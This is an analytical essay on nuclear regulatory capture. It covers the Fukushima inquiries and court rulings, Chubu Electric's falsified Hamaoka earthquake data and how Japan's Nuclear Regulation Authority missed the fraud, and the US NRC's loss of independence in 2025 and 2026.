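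Parliamentary supervision developed more slowly. A law requires the Cabinet to report to the Diet every year on its response to the commission, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *令和２年度 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会の報告書を受けて講じた措置（概要資料）*. But the commission addressed its recommendations for a supervisory committee and further independent inquiries to the Diet itself. By Kurokawa and Ninomiya's account, the lower house had called the commission's members to only one hearing since they reported, and the upper house had taken no substantial action. In May 2017 the lower house's special committee on nuclear power got an advisory board of seven experts, chaired by Kurokawa.

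## Other explanations of the Fukushima failure

NAIIC, the Diet's commission, concluded that the electricity companies had captured their regulators. Two other outside inquiries also found that the regulators had failed, but put more weight on understaffing, unclear responsibilities and the state's enthusiasm for nuclear power. Later trials produced further evidence, mostly about what the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had known before the tsunami.

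### An overstretched agency

The Cabinet set up its own inquiry in May 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, an emeritus professor and expert on how accidents happen. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party had governed Japan while the companies built its reactors, and it feared that the inquiry would blame past governments, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the investigations. The party joined others in proposing the law that created NAIIC.

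The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, led by Hatamura, squarely blamed TEPCO but hardly discussed the ties between companies and officials. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) mainly describes the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) as overstretched. NISA knew it should bring Japanese standards in line with international ones but mostly failed to do so. It had few people to spare for dealing with foreign regulators because domestic administration came first. According to the committee, nobody had estimated the probability of a tsunami causing a severe accident because the methods were immature and the earthquake reviews that began in 2006 took up people's time.

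Overwork at NISA is a serious alternative explanation to capture. It could help explain why NISA never passed on the American precautions against losing large parts of a plant, an omission that TEPCO complained about in its own inquiry. It explains less well why NISA accepted TEPCO's incomplete earthquake report, since rejecting the report would have taken little work. Hatamura's committee also recommended separating the new regulator from the promotion of nuclear power, which would make little sense if a staff shortage had been the only problem.

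Some of the disagreement with NAIIC probably arose because the inquiries had different evidence. Hatamura's committee interviewed 772 people, but mostly in private and without any legal power to make them cooperate. NAIIC could demand documents, and its case for capture relies heavily on the companies' plans for negotiating with the regulators. Without such documents, an inquiry would find it easier to identify the regulators' mistakes than the lobbying behind them.

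Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, organised a private inquiry that reported in February 2012. (Kiyoshi Kurokawa led it at first, then left to chair NAIIC.) Its members interviewed more than 300 people, but TEPCO's top executives refused to talk to them or release documents.

Like NAIIC, the private inquiry called the disaster man-made and held TEPCO and both regulators responsible. But it attributed the regulators' weakness largely to how the government was organised. Two ministries promoted nuclear power while influencing safety rules. NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) shared regulation without a clear division of labour. The companies had far more money and expertise than either regulator, and the civil service preferred generalists to specialists. Suzuki recounts in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that the inquiry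 also thought opponents' lawsuits had turned safety into a question of legal compliance.

It is hard to tell whether Japan's nuclear regulator was captured or just muddled. When a regulator does nothing, the reactor keeps running, which is usually what the company wants. Most of the Japanese regulator's errors were omissions, so the fact that they favoured the industry is weaker evidence of capture than it would be if the regulator had actively relaxed its rules.

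### What TEPCO kept from its regulator

In 2019, Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* began a follow-up to the private inquiry and published the results in February 2021. By then, TEPCO's engineers had testified in court. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* (2026) used their testimony to reconstruct how the company put off protecting the plant against tsunamis.

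In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the probability at about 20% within 30 years for the trench as a whole. In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate used this assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the reactor buildings stood at 10 metres. TEPCO's civil engineers started studying sea walls and breakwaters. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to keep the old tsunami estimate while the Japan Society of Civil Engineers studied the question.

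The head of the engineers' group saw Muto's postponement as "buying time". A senior manager who had opposed acting on the figure later told prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds. In 2009 the engineers tried again, proposing a team from several departments, but another manager asked how they could trouble busy manufacturers when the height of the water was not settled. Muto's postponement had left the height unsettled, and this was now a reason for further delay.

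NISA did not have the 15.7-metre figure for most of this time. TEPCO kept the plant running without reporting the estimate until just before the accident, as Justice Mamoru Miura pointed out in his dissent in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc.* (2022), which concerned the state's liability to evacuees. An independent regulator relying on the same file would also have lacked the figure, so TEPCO's failure to report it explains part of NISA's inaction after 2008.

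This explanation does not account for what NISA did in 2002, when the experts' assessment was already public. According to Miura, NISA asked TEPCO about the assessment that August and told the company to find out its basis. TEPCO consulted one member of the panel, who reported having objected to the conclusion. The company then told NISA that it would deal with the question using probabilities, and NISA accepted this.

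This is some of the best evidence in the Japanese case that TEPCO exploited NISA's dependence on it for information. NISA had relied on TEPCO to find out what the government's own seismologists thought, and TEPCO reported a dissenter's view and a plan to do nothing immediately. A more independent regulator would surely have asked the seismologists itself. NISA may simply have been lazy, but TEPCO's choice of what to present helped the company avoid a new calculation.

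NISA had also accepted very incomplete statistics. In 2002 and 2004 TEPCO published estimates that the containment at each of Units 1 to 4 would fail between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years. These figures left out earthquakes and tsunamis. In December 2004 the company had an estimate that the chance of a tsunami higher than the site was slightly less than 1 in 100,000 per year, hundreds of times the published rate of containment failure. Okuyama thinks such a wave was almost certain to damage the core. TEPCO later said that it was still developing its methods for assessing tsunami risk, but in that case it should have labelled the published figures as incomplete instead of letting people think they covered the main dangers.

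### "Made in Japan"

In his preface to NAIIC's English summary, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a "reluctance to question authority". *Lessons From Fukushima* points out that the Japanese version did not directly blame culture. The preface also did not necessarily represent the views of the other commission members.

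The objection to the cultural explanation is that it excuses the people and institutions that made the decisions. If any Japanese official would have accepted TEPCO's answer in 2002, the official who did accept it bears little blame. The explanation also offers little guidance for reform, because legislation cannot change a nation's habits as it can a regulator's powers.

Kurokawa's description has some truth to it. A TEPCO manager told one engineer to win over about 80% of the relevant departments before bringing a proposal to a meeting, and he encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to their superiors in the smoking room. Bad news will be slow to reach the leaders of an organisation that works like this.

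Deference inside large organisations seems to explain the failure better than anything peculiar to Japan. TEPCO's engineers did question authority, in 2008 and again in 2009, and their managers overruled them. During the accident Masao Yoshida, who ran the plant, ignored an instruction from a senior TEPCO figure to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1. Okuyama compares the 2008 decision to one made the night before the American space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when managers at a rocket manufacturer overruled engineers who opposed the launch. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an inspector at the American NRC spent five months trying to be heard.

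NAIIC's formal conclusions are more useful than the preface because they point to specific arrangements that a government could change, such as NISA's place inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission said the root causes were "the organisational and regulatory systems", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). The conclusions do not single out individuals for blame either, so part of the objection to the preface also applies to them.

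### A policy run by the state

The private inquiry described Japanese nuclear power as a national policy carried out by private companies. On this view, the government decided in the 1950s that Japan would have nuclear power, and companies and regulators worked towards that goal. Companies could excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards, while the government could say safety was the operator's job. Suzuki, in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, argues that this arrangement survived the accident and still leaves it unclear who is ultimately responsible.

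Justice Hiroyuki Kanno took a similar view in the 2022 case, although he sided with the state on liability. He wrote that the whole nation had promoted nuclear power and that companies had built and run their plants under the state's standards. He concluded that the state should bear the greatest share of responsibility for helping victims, whether or not it had been negligent.

If the state was in charge, we would expect NISA to have followed its parent ministry, METI, even when the companies wanted something else, and we would expect signs of officials passing down instructions. If the companies were in charge, we would expect NISA to have followed the requests of their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), even when METI was indifferent or disagreed. But METI and the companies usually both wanted the reactors to keep running, so most of NISA's lenient decisions fit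 either explanation.

Some evidence supports the state-led account. NISA resisted better emergency planning partly to protect a government plan for plutonium fuel. TEPCO also deferred to the government during the accident. The plant was told to stop injecting seawater because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Two days later, TEPCO's president overruled the plant's engineers on how to save Unit 2 and followed the advice of the NSC's chairman instead. One would not expect a company to defer like this to regulators it controls, though it may be more deferential than usual in the middle of a catastrophe.

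Other evidence points to the companies. FEPC's campaign against applying new rules to old reactors served their interests. TEPCO also tried to influence government science. On 3 March 2011, its engineers and others from the industry met science ministry officials who were updating the 2002 earthquake assessment. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly hit the coast near the plant. TEPCO asked for different wording, and by 8 March the officials had added that there was not enough data to say whether such earthquakes had recurred. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to be accurate. The change came too late to affect the accident, but it shows officials accommodating a company in private on a question that scientists should have settled.

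An email from February 2011 is evidence against the most extreme version of either theory. In it, a TEPCO engineer told Muto that a NISA examiner had said the agency might issue instructions to the companies once the new assessment came out. NAIIC wrote that oversight "effectively ceases" under capture, but at least one official was still considering using NISA's powers, and TEPCO took the possibility seriously.

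State policy probably explains why nobody in government would consider closing reactors, while the companies' influence better explains which rules the regulators weakened or delayed. Political direction explains the decisions where NAIIC recorded no lobbying at least as well as capture does, although nobody has produced an order from METI to NISA on tsunamis.

### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Two other nuclear plants on the same coast, both regulated by NISA, survived the tsunami. Tohoku Electric had built Onagawa almost 15 metres above sea level, and the water rose to about 13 metres. The earthquake had lowered the ground by about a metre, so the margin was small. At Tokai Daini, Japan Atomic Power had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps, but workers had not finished sealing it. The flood disabled a pump that cooled one of the three emergency generators, and the other two generators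 kept working.

Fukushima Daiichi, Onagawa and Tokai Daini all had the same national regulator, so capture of that regulator can't explain why only Fukushima Daiichi melted down. The operators' choices and the heights of the ground and the waves explain more of the difference. NAIIC called it a "lucky coincidence" that Onagawa and Tokai Daini escaped, because it thought neither had prepared properly for tsunamis. That seems fair about the narrow margins but a little harsh on the operators, who had at least built on higher ground or begun improvements.

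TEPCO could also have taken cheap precautions like those at Tokai Daini. Between December 2008 and September 2009, Japan Atomic Power fitted waterproof doors and other barriers to its buildings there for 33 million yen. The 2011 flood didn't reach the main buildings, so these measures did not save the plant, but a Japanese operator had thought them worthwhile before the accident. TEPCO part-owned Japan Atomic Power and sent engineers to work for the company. In July 2008, eight days before Muto's decision, one of his engineers explained to Japan Atomic Power and Tohoku Electric why TEPCO expected to use the government's tsunami assessment.

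Fukushima Daiichi can also be compared with Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant. At Daiichi's Unit 3, operators shut down a cooling system before they had another ready, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours. At Daini, staff generally checked that a replacement worked before switching. Daini still had outside power, which made the work easier, but Hatamura's committee judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate even allowing for this.

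None of this clears NISA. A regulator exists partly to set a minimum safety standard for the operators who would otherwise do least. If the regulator fails to set one, each plant's safety depends on its owner's caution, and TEPCO had been less cautious than its neighbour.

### What the courts decided

Evacuees sued the government as well as TEPCO. By June 2022, lower courts had ruled in 23 cases. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the courts found both the government and TEPCO negligent in 12 and ordered only TEPCO to pay in the other 11.

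That month the Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the state by three to one, with Miura dissenting. The majority thought that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant on the basis of the 2002 assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall against the wave it calculated in 2008. That wave would have come from the southeast and flooded the area around the buildings to a depth of about 2.6 metres. The real tsunami also came over the eastern side and was up to 5.5 metres deep. The majority concluded that the wall would probably not have stopped it, so the state's inaction had not legally caused the accident.

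The majority did not decide whether the state could have foreseen a dangerous tsunami, or whether its failure to act was lawful. But according to JAIF, a nuclear industry forum, the understanding of the government's chief cabinet secretary was that "non-exercise by the state of its regulatory powers is not illegal."

Miura thought the minister should have issued an order by about July 2003. A sea wall would have taken years to build, so TEPCO would also have had to waterproof the rooms containing the emergency power equipment. He believed this would probably have prevented the accident. Kanno replied that before 2011 experts did not regard waterproofing as a reliable defence against tsunamis. The work at Tokai Daini supports Miura's view that waterproofing was practical, but one company's doors do not establish a general standard.

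The dissent also conflicts with Kurokawa and Ninomiya's claim that Japan had no legal framework for backfitting. The state argued that the minister could not order changes to a plant's basic design. In Miura's view, the existing electricity law already allowed the minister to order repairs or suspend operation, and the state had misinterpreted it for years. If he was right, an independent regulator could have done much more than NISA believed possible.

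In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of the executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen the massive tsunami (Daily Herald, 2022). One of the three, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Muto and the former vice president Ichiro Takekuro.

In July 2022 the same district court ruled for TEPCO's shareholders and ordered Katsumata and three other former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen ($94 billion). Yamaguchi (2022), in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, reported the court's view that they could have prevented the disaster by taking the available science more seriously. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, holding that the executives had not had sufficient grounds to foresee the tsunami.

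These rulings do not settle whether the industry had captured NISA. The criminal and shareholder cases concerned the duties of individual executives, not the regulator. The 2022 judgment concerned the regulator, but it depended on whether an order would have prevented the accident. A finding of capture requires no harm beyond exposing people to the danger, even if the eventual disaster was too large to stop. A regulator can also be legally liable for incompetence without any industry influence.

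An inquiry into regulatory capture also cannot adopt the courts' standard of reasonable conduct unchanged. The Supreme Court majority based its view of what TEPCO would have built on the tsunami defences that were normal before 2011, but the industry had helped shape the accepted method for estimating tsunami heights. If industry influence keeps precautions weak, those precautions can later make the regulator's inaction look reasonable in court.

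The 2025 rulings give some support to the view that the failure was an honest error, because judges who heard the evidence at length doubted that the 2002 assessment was a firm enough basis for holding anyone responsible. But a regulator needs much less certainty to ask for a new calculation than a court needs to convict an executive, and NISA could have asked for one in 2002.

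## Japan's new regulator and the falsified Hamaoka earthquake data

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has stronger powers than the two regulators it replaced, and it has used them against the industry more than once. But in 2023, after reviewing the earthquake risk at the Hamaoka plant for nine years, it accepted a figure that the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, had rigged. The case is a test of how far independence protects a regulator that still gets its evidence from the company it regulates.

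### What the NRA can do and what it has done

The NRA is an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry, whereas NISA belonged to the economy ministry (METI). No minister may direct the NRA's decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and it must report to the Diet on its work each year. Its staff are subject to the no-return rule that the Diet commission recommended, but that rule doesn't prevent the NRA from taking staff from the ministries that promote nuclear power. In July 2022, former METI officials held the three top posts in the NRA's secretariat.

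Severe-accident preparation and backfitting became compulsory in July 2013. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a working reactor, Sendai 1, because the company had missed the deadline for finishing a backup control facility for use in a terrorist attack. The NRA had refused to extend the deadline.

In November 2024 the NRA went further and rejected an application to restart Tsuruga 2, its first refusal under the 2013 rules. Those rules prohibit companies from putting important safety equipment above a fault that could move. Investigators had found a fault about 300 metres from the reactor building, and the owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not show that it was inactive or that it stopped short of the building. The burden of proof was on the company, whereas at Davis-Besse many staff at the American regulator thought they needed proof of a violation before they could act. The refusal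 was expensive for Japan Atomic Power, which had only one other reactor it still hoped to run.

During the Tsuruga review in 2020, the NRA discovered that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application documents without saying so. The NRA suspended the review and inspected the company. From then on, it knew that an applicant might alter geological evidence.

### The dispute over reactor lifetimes

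The best evidence of pressure on the NRA concerns the limit on how long reactors may operate. After Fukushima, the reactor safety law set the limit at 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In 2022 the government decided to let companies exclude time offline from the total, and to move the limit into the electricity law, which METI administers.

The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, did not resist the change. According to the record of his press conference on 26 October 2022, he regarded the length of operation as a question of energy policy, on which the NRA could not give an opinion. The commissioners had first taken this view two years earlier. In February 2023 they voted four to one to approve new inspections for ageing reactors to accompany the change. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against because he thought the change was not based on new science and did not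 make reactors safer. Another commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted in favour but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the decision. The Diet passed the law in May.

Yamanaka's position is defensible, because a reactor does not become unsafe the day it turns 40 and the NRA kept the power to stop any reactor that fails its inspections. But a fixed limit is harder to dispute than a technical judgement, and the NRA gave it up on the government's timetable. This looks more like political direction than capture, because although the companies also benefited, a publicly announced government policy is enough to explain the vote.

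Campaigners see a longer decline. In the slides *劣化する原子力規制* (2026), Mitsuta of Friends of the Earth Japan complains that the NRA has since given companies more time to build their anti-terrorism facilities. Mitsuta also accuses it of meeting repeatedly with the industry association ATENA but never with critical experts or citizens' groups. If this is accurate, the meetings give the industry a channel for influence, though the slides do not connect them to a particular decision.

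### How Chubu said it chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut the plant in 2011 at the government's request. It applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

To restart Hamaoka, Chubu had to establish the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. A higher figure means more reinforcement and a longer wait to restart. Chubu had to calculate the shaking from many possible earthquakes, and 225 of those calculations later came under suspicion.

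Chubu explained the method in its interim report, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026). A computer simulates a large earthquake by adding up many small ones spread across the fault. Random numbers fill in details that nobody can know in advance, such as where in each patch of the fault the waves start. Different random numbers therefore produce different seismic waves from the same fault, some stronger than others.

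In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it dealt with this variation by computing 20 waves, averaging their effects on structures that vibrate at different speeds, and choosing the wave closest to that average as the "representative wave". This is a sensible way to get a realistic wave of typical strength, as long as nobody hand-picks the 20 waves.

One of the two ways Chubu picked representative earthquake waves was to have many sets of 20 waves computed, each with a genuine representative wave, and submit the set that suited it. Its staff were doing this by 2012 at the latest, with perhaps 100 sets for a single earthquake.

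From 2018 they also used a bolder method. They put all the waves from these sets into a spreadsheet (2,000 waves for 100 sets) and shortlisted those that stayed within a design limit they had already drawn up. They picked one they liked from the shortlist, then searched all 2,000 for 19 others that would make it the wave closest to the new set's average.

### Making a low value look average

Suppose a computer produces 13 waves with strengths of 650, 700, 800, 850, 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,150, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,350, which average 1,000. To keep the example small, suppose the company has to show the regulator five waves instead of 20.

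| Procedure | Waves shown to the regulator | Average | Representative wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: submit the first five computed | 700, 850, 1,000, 1,150, 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute several sets and submit a low one | 650, 850, 900, 1,050, 1,150 | 920 | 900 |
| Pick 800 first, then find four to fit | 650, 700, 800, 900, 950 | 800 | 800 |

Every number in the table is a real result from the simulation, and in every row the representative wave really is the closest to the average of its set. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic in the last row will find no mistake. The missing information is that the company computed eight other waves, most of them stronger, and left them out. (The real comparison covers shaking in three directions and at many frequencies, but the trick is the same.)

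The example also suggests why Chubu needed the second method. Suppose that individual waves follow a bell curve around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200. Averages of 20 waves vary much less, with a standard deviation of 200/√20, or about 45. The lowest average among 100 unmanipulated sets will usually be around 890, so choosing between sets can lower the result by only about 11%. But among 2,000 individual waves, more than 100 will be below 700, and it is easy to choose 19 suitable waves to go with one of those. Chubu's staff generally turned to the second method after finding no wave they could use in the sets from the first.

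For some combined earthquakes, where one fault sets off another, they expected such strong shaking that they skipped the first method. They looked for waves no more than about 10% above their existing design limit, then consulted the engineers responsible for the plant's equipment and buildings before choosing one. The equipment therefore helped to determine the earthquake that was supposed to set how strong it had to be.

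### A demanding review that missed the fraud

The second method began after the NRA made the review harder. In May 2018 it told Chubu to include an earthquake on a fault called A-17, which leaves no trace at the surface but runs close to the plant. It also told the company to assume that nearby earthquakes could start at shallower depths, and Chubu changed the minimum depth from 8 km to 5 km. A captured regulator would be unlikely to make such demands. Chubu had to redo its calculations, and its staff then started choosing waves individually.

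The cheating may have started before the NRA existed, in which case the NRA's strictness would not explain how it began. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites a source who traced it to Chubu's efforts to restart Unit 5 after an earthquake in August 2009, when NISA was still the regulator. The shaking at Unit 5 was several times stronger than at neighbouring reactors and partly exceeded its design limits.

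In September 2023, the NRA accepted a maximum acceleration of 1,200 gal for Hamaoka, about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity. Ishiwatari was the commissioner responsible at the decisive meeting, according to the NRA's minutes, *原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 第1191回 議事録* (2023). Seven months earlier he had cast the only vote against longer reactor lifetimes, and he also led the review that ended in the refusal of Tsuruga 2. He is unlikely to have passed Chubu's figure as a favour to the industry.

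There had been some warning signs. In May 2018, the NRA asked Chubu to find out why its documents repeatedly lacked evidence that the review needed, and Chubu assigned an experienced engineer from outside the team to check the documents. In a July 2021 submission, Chubu reported and corrected mistakes in its ground-motion work. Neither sign pointed to fraud, and a reviewer might reasonably trust a company more for admitting its mistakes. Still, both were good reasons to compare a few of Chubu's results with the original calculations.

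From August 2018, staff in Chubu's civil engineering department repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe how the team really chose its waves, but nobody changed them. Whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). An outside committee appointed by Chubu thought pressure from top managers might have driven the team to cheat. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review. The committee did not directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation.

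### A tip, and a request for the contractor's reports

Someone reported the fraud in February 2025 under a whistleblower scheme in the reactor safety law, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The NRA had not discovered it through its review. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept this case confidential to protect the informant and investigate properly.

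NRA staff met Chubu four times between May and October 2025. After the first meeting, Chubu's civil engineering department assured the company's president that it could explain everything on technical grounds. At the fourth, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the original contracts and reports of the firm that had run the simulations.

The request exposed the manipulation because the contractor's reports showed that it had computed many sets of waves and that Chubu had chosen among them. Some reports openly recorded that waves had been swapped. Within four weeks the department told Chubu's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation to give the NRA. Chubu admitted the manipulation to the NRA on 18 December and to the public on 5 January 2026. The NRA stopped its review of the plant, and nine days later it issued a legal order for a full account.

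Chubu also tampered with the evidence during the investigation, rewriting data for 69 of the 225 calculations after the meetings began in May 2025, according to findings by the NRA's secretariat reported in Nuclear Engineering International. "We suspect there was a cover-up," Yamanaka told reporters, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

On 14 September 2026, the outside committee reported false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of the 225 calculations (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). It could not judge the other 17 because too few documents survived. In March, Chubu could confirm from the contractor's reports that the first method was used in only 105 cases and the second in three, although staff had spoken of using the second in 80.

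Chubu announced the same day that it would withdraw both applications and that its president and chairman would resign. It intends to reapply after reforming itself.

METI was the first to order reforms. On 30 October it judged that Chubu needed a business improvement order under the electricity law, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産省、中部電力に業務改善命令へ* (2026). The order covered Hamaoka and two other cases. Chubu responded on 26 November with a plan of 36 measures and asked seven former executives to return pay, 日本時事新聞 reported. The NRA had not announced its own penalty by early December. On 1 December, Xinhua cited Japanese media reports, based on unnamed sources, that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case at the most serious of four levels and that a penalty was expected by the end of the year.

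### Should a regulator expect lies?

The commissioners reacted angrily in January but have been more reluctant to change how they conduct reviews. Yamanaka called the affair "an outrage against safety regulations" and thought the NRA would have to redo the review, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*.

Sugiyama gave the fullest defence of the existing approach in a speech to the industry's own safety institute (Sugiyama 2026, *JANSI Annual Conference 2026 挨拶*). He accepted that the NRA had to respond somehow but argued, as a personal view, that it could not realistically review applications on the assumption that they contained lies. His objection was mainly about trust, rather than cost or technical difficulty. A review is a long argument between engineers, and he thought it worked only if each side trusted the other's competence and morals,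 because discussion becomes difficult once the regulator suspects deceit. He also doubted that companies could usefully review one another's applications.

He is right that nobody can hold a technical discussion while demanding proof of every sentence. But a regulator can make routine checks on every applicant without accusing any of them, just as accountants examine a sample of invoices from honest clients. His argument for trusting applicants also weakened in 2020, when the NRA caught Japan Atomic Power rewriting its data.

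Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, raised the question there on 24 November. He said the outside committee's report showed that the Chubu staff had feared an independent recalculation by the NRA more than anything else, and that some of the misconduct would not have happened if they had expected one. Yamanaka answered that the NRA was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable, but would not run its own calculations. *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) reports the exchange. It appeared in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, which opposes nuclear power and had reason to report the exchange unfavourably. If Tatsumi described the committee's finding accurately, it is direct evidence, from the people who cheated, of what would have stopped them.

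The committee also criticized the NRA, suggesting in its closing remarks that the agency's reviews might demand too much safety and noting that no third party checks them, according to J-CAST News' *中部電力の地震データ不正問題* (2026). It added that no one can give a simple answer about shaking from deep underground. Yamanaka replied that the case was plainly fabrication and deceit.

The committee has a point that experts can honestly disagree about how hard the ground will shake. A company that thinks its regulator is unreasonable also has little recourse. Those reasons would have justified Chubu in arguing openly for a lower figure, but not in telling the NRA that it had followed one method while using another.

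It is still unclear how much the manipulation changed the estimated shaking. Yamanaka told the Diet of a report that the estimate Chubu submitted was 10–20% too low. Tatsumi objected that this figure came from a single case and was neither the average nor the maximum. In March, Chubu could not say what the estimate would have been without the manipulation.

The NRA then made its own mistakes with the same evidence. Tatsumi asked for the charts behind Yamanaka's answer, and an NRA employee used AI to sharpen a blurred copy. The first version contained unreadable characters. A replacement labelled the vertical axis "acceleration" instead of "velocity", and its curves had the wrong shape. Shimbun Akahata reported on 4 December that Tatsumi's office found the errors by comparing the charts with the committee's report. Yamanaka apologised and told his staff to check the accuracy of anything they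 make with AI. The errors were unrelated to the original fraud, but in both cases someone had to compare a plausible chart with its source document to discover that it was wrong.

### Deception, not capture

The NRA harmed the public interest by accepting 1,200 gal as the shaking Hamaoka must withstand, even though the plant's reactors stayed shut throughout. That figure rested on falsified calculations, and Chubu had hoped to finish the reviews of the plant's buildings, equipment and faults by spring 2026. Without the tip, engineers might have assessed the whole plant against the wrong level of shaking.

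Chubu caused the mistake by lying. The published findings do not show that it offered jobs, threatened to sue, or lobbied the NRA to accept a weak method. The NRA made the company consider more dangerous earthquakes, spent nine years on its review, and pursued the tip until the company confessed, all while the government was trying to speed up restarts. Officials at the old regulator had known that the work on Fukushima Daiichi was overdue and allowed the delay, whereas the NRA did not know that Chubu's calculations were false.

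It is harder to say what another regulator would have done with the same file. The 20 waves were consistent with each other, so an independent reviewer who relied on the application would have accepted them too. A more sceptical reviewer might have asked for the contractor's reports, and Chubu's case collapsed so quickly in 2025 that these would probably have exposed the falsification. The NRA could have requested them at any time. The explanation is therefore that Chubu deceived a regulator that depended on it for information, though the NRA deserves some blame for never testing the evidence.

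Cultural capture remains possible. The NRA's belief in trusting applicants is convenient for the industry, and a commissioner defended it at an industry conference. Mitsuta also cites an allegation by campaigners suing over ageing reactors that the NRA did not check the original data on metal samples from Takahama 1. But nobody has traced the habit of trusting applicants to industry influence. Regulators can easily develop it without that influence, because checking takes time and every review already runs late. The NRA's refusal to run independent calculations even after Hamaoka is more troubling than the original failure, and evidence that companies had lobbied for that refusal would considerably strengthen the case for capture.

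### Checks that would have caught it

The easiest check, reading the contractor's full reports, is the one that eventually worked. If the NRA had done this for a few calculations chosen at random, it would have had a good chance of finding the extra sets, because so many of the reports contained the evidence. The traceability rule that Yamanaka is considering could make this routine, but only if somebody at the NRA checks the records. A company that knows the regulator will read such reports may also stop its contractors from writing things down. Documentation was already so poor in 77 of the 225 cases that Chubu could not classify them in March.

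The NRA could also have stopped Chubu from choosing the waves. The random numbers in these simulations come from starting values that Chubu was free to change. If the NRA had supplied those values after both sides agreed on the fault and the ground conditions, there would have been only one set of 20 waves. The contractor would have run it once, and the NRA could have asked someone else to repeat a few of the runs.

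An independent calculation would have cost more, but it would not have had to cover everything. In the bell-curve example, 95% of the time, an honestly calculated average of 20 new waves will fall between about 910 and 1,090. A company average of 800 would be obvious. An average of 890, picked as the lowest from 100 honestly generated sets, might pass as luck once, but not if the company's figures were low in dozens of cases.

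Better protection for dissenters might have worked sooner than any of these. Chubu's staff were objecting by 2018, but the NRA learned of the fraud only in 2025. Wakasugi, a software engineer who read the committee's report, observed in a September 2026 blog post that the company's internal hotline and its outside checker had both failed. The whistleblower scheme that finally exposed the fraud sends complaints directly to the NRA, so nobody at the company can dismiss them first.

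The industry group ATENA is also compiling a standard process for setting design ground motion, which could make it harder for a company to invent its own. But NISA's tsunami method also came partly from the companies, so the NRA would need its own seismologists to test ATENA's process before accepting results that depend on it.

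## The US regulator under White House direction, 2025–2026

The Japanese regulator that Chubu deceived over Hamaoka does not take orders from any minister. The American NRC used to have similar protection but has lost most of it since early 2025. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules, the President can dismiss its commissioners at will, and officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, help direct its reform. Much of what the public knows about this comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so the evidence is weaker than the sworn testimony behind the Kemeny report.

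### New orders for the NRC

In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that in practice the NRC can publish a draft only once it and the White House office agree on the text, and that the President decides if they can't. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that outsiders can no longer tell how much politicians have influenced a rule.

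This review has not always helped the industry. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

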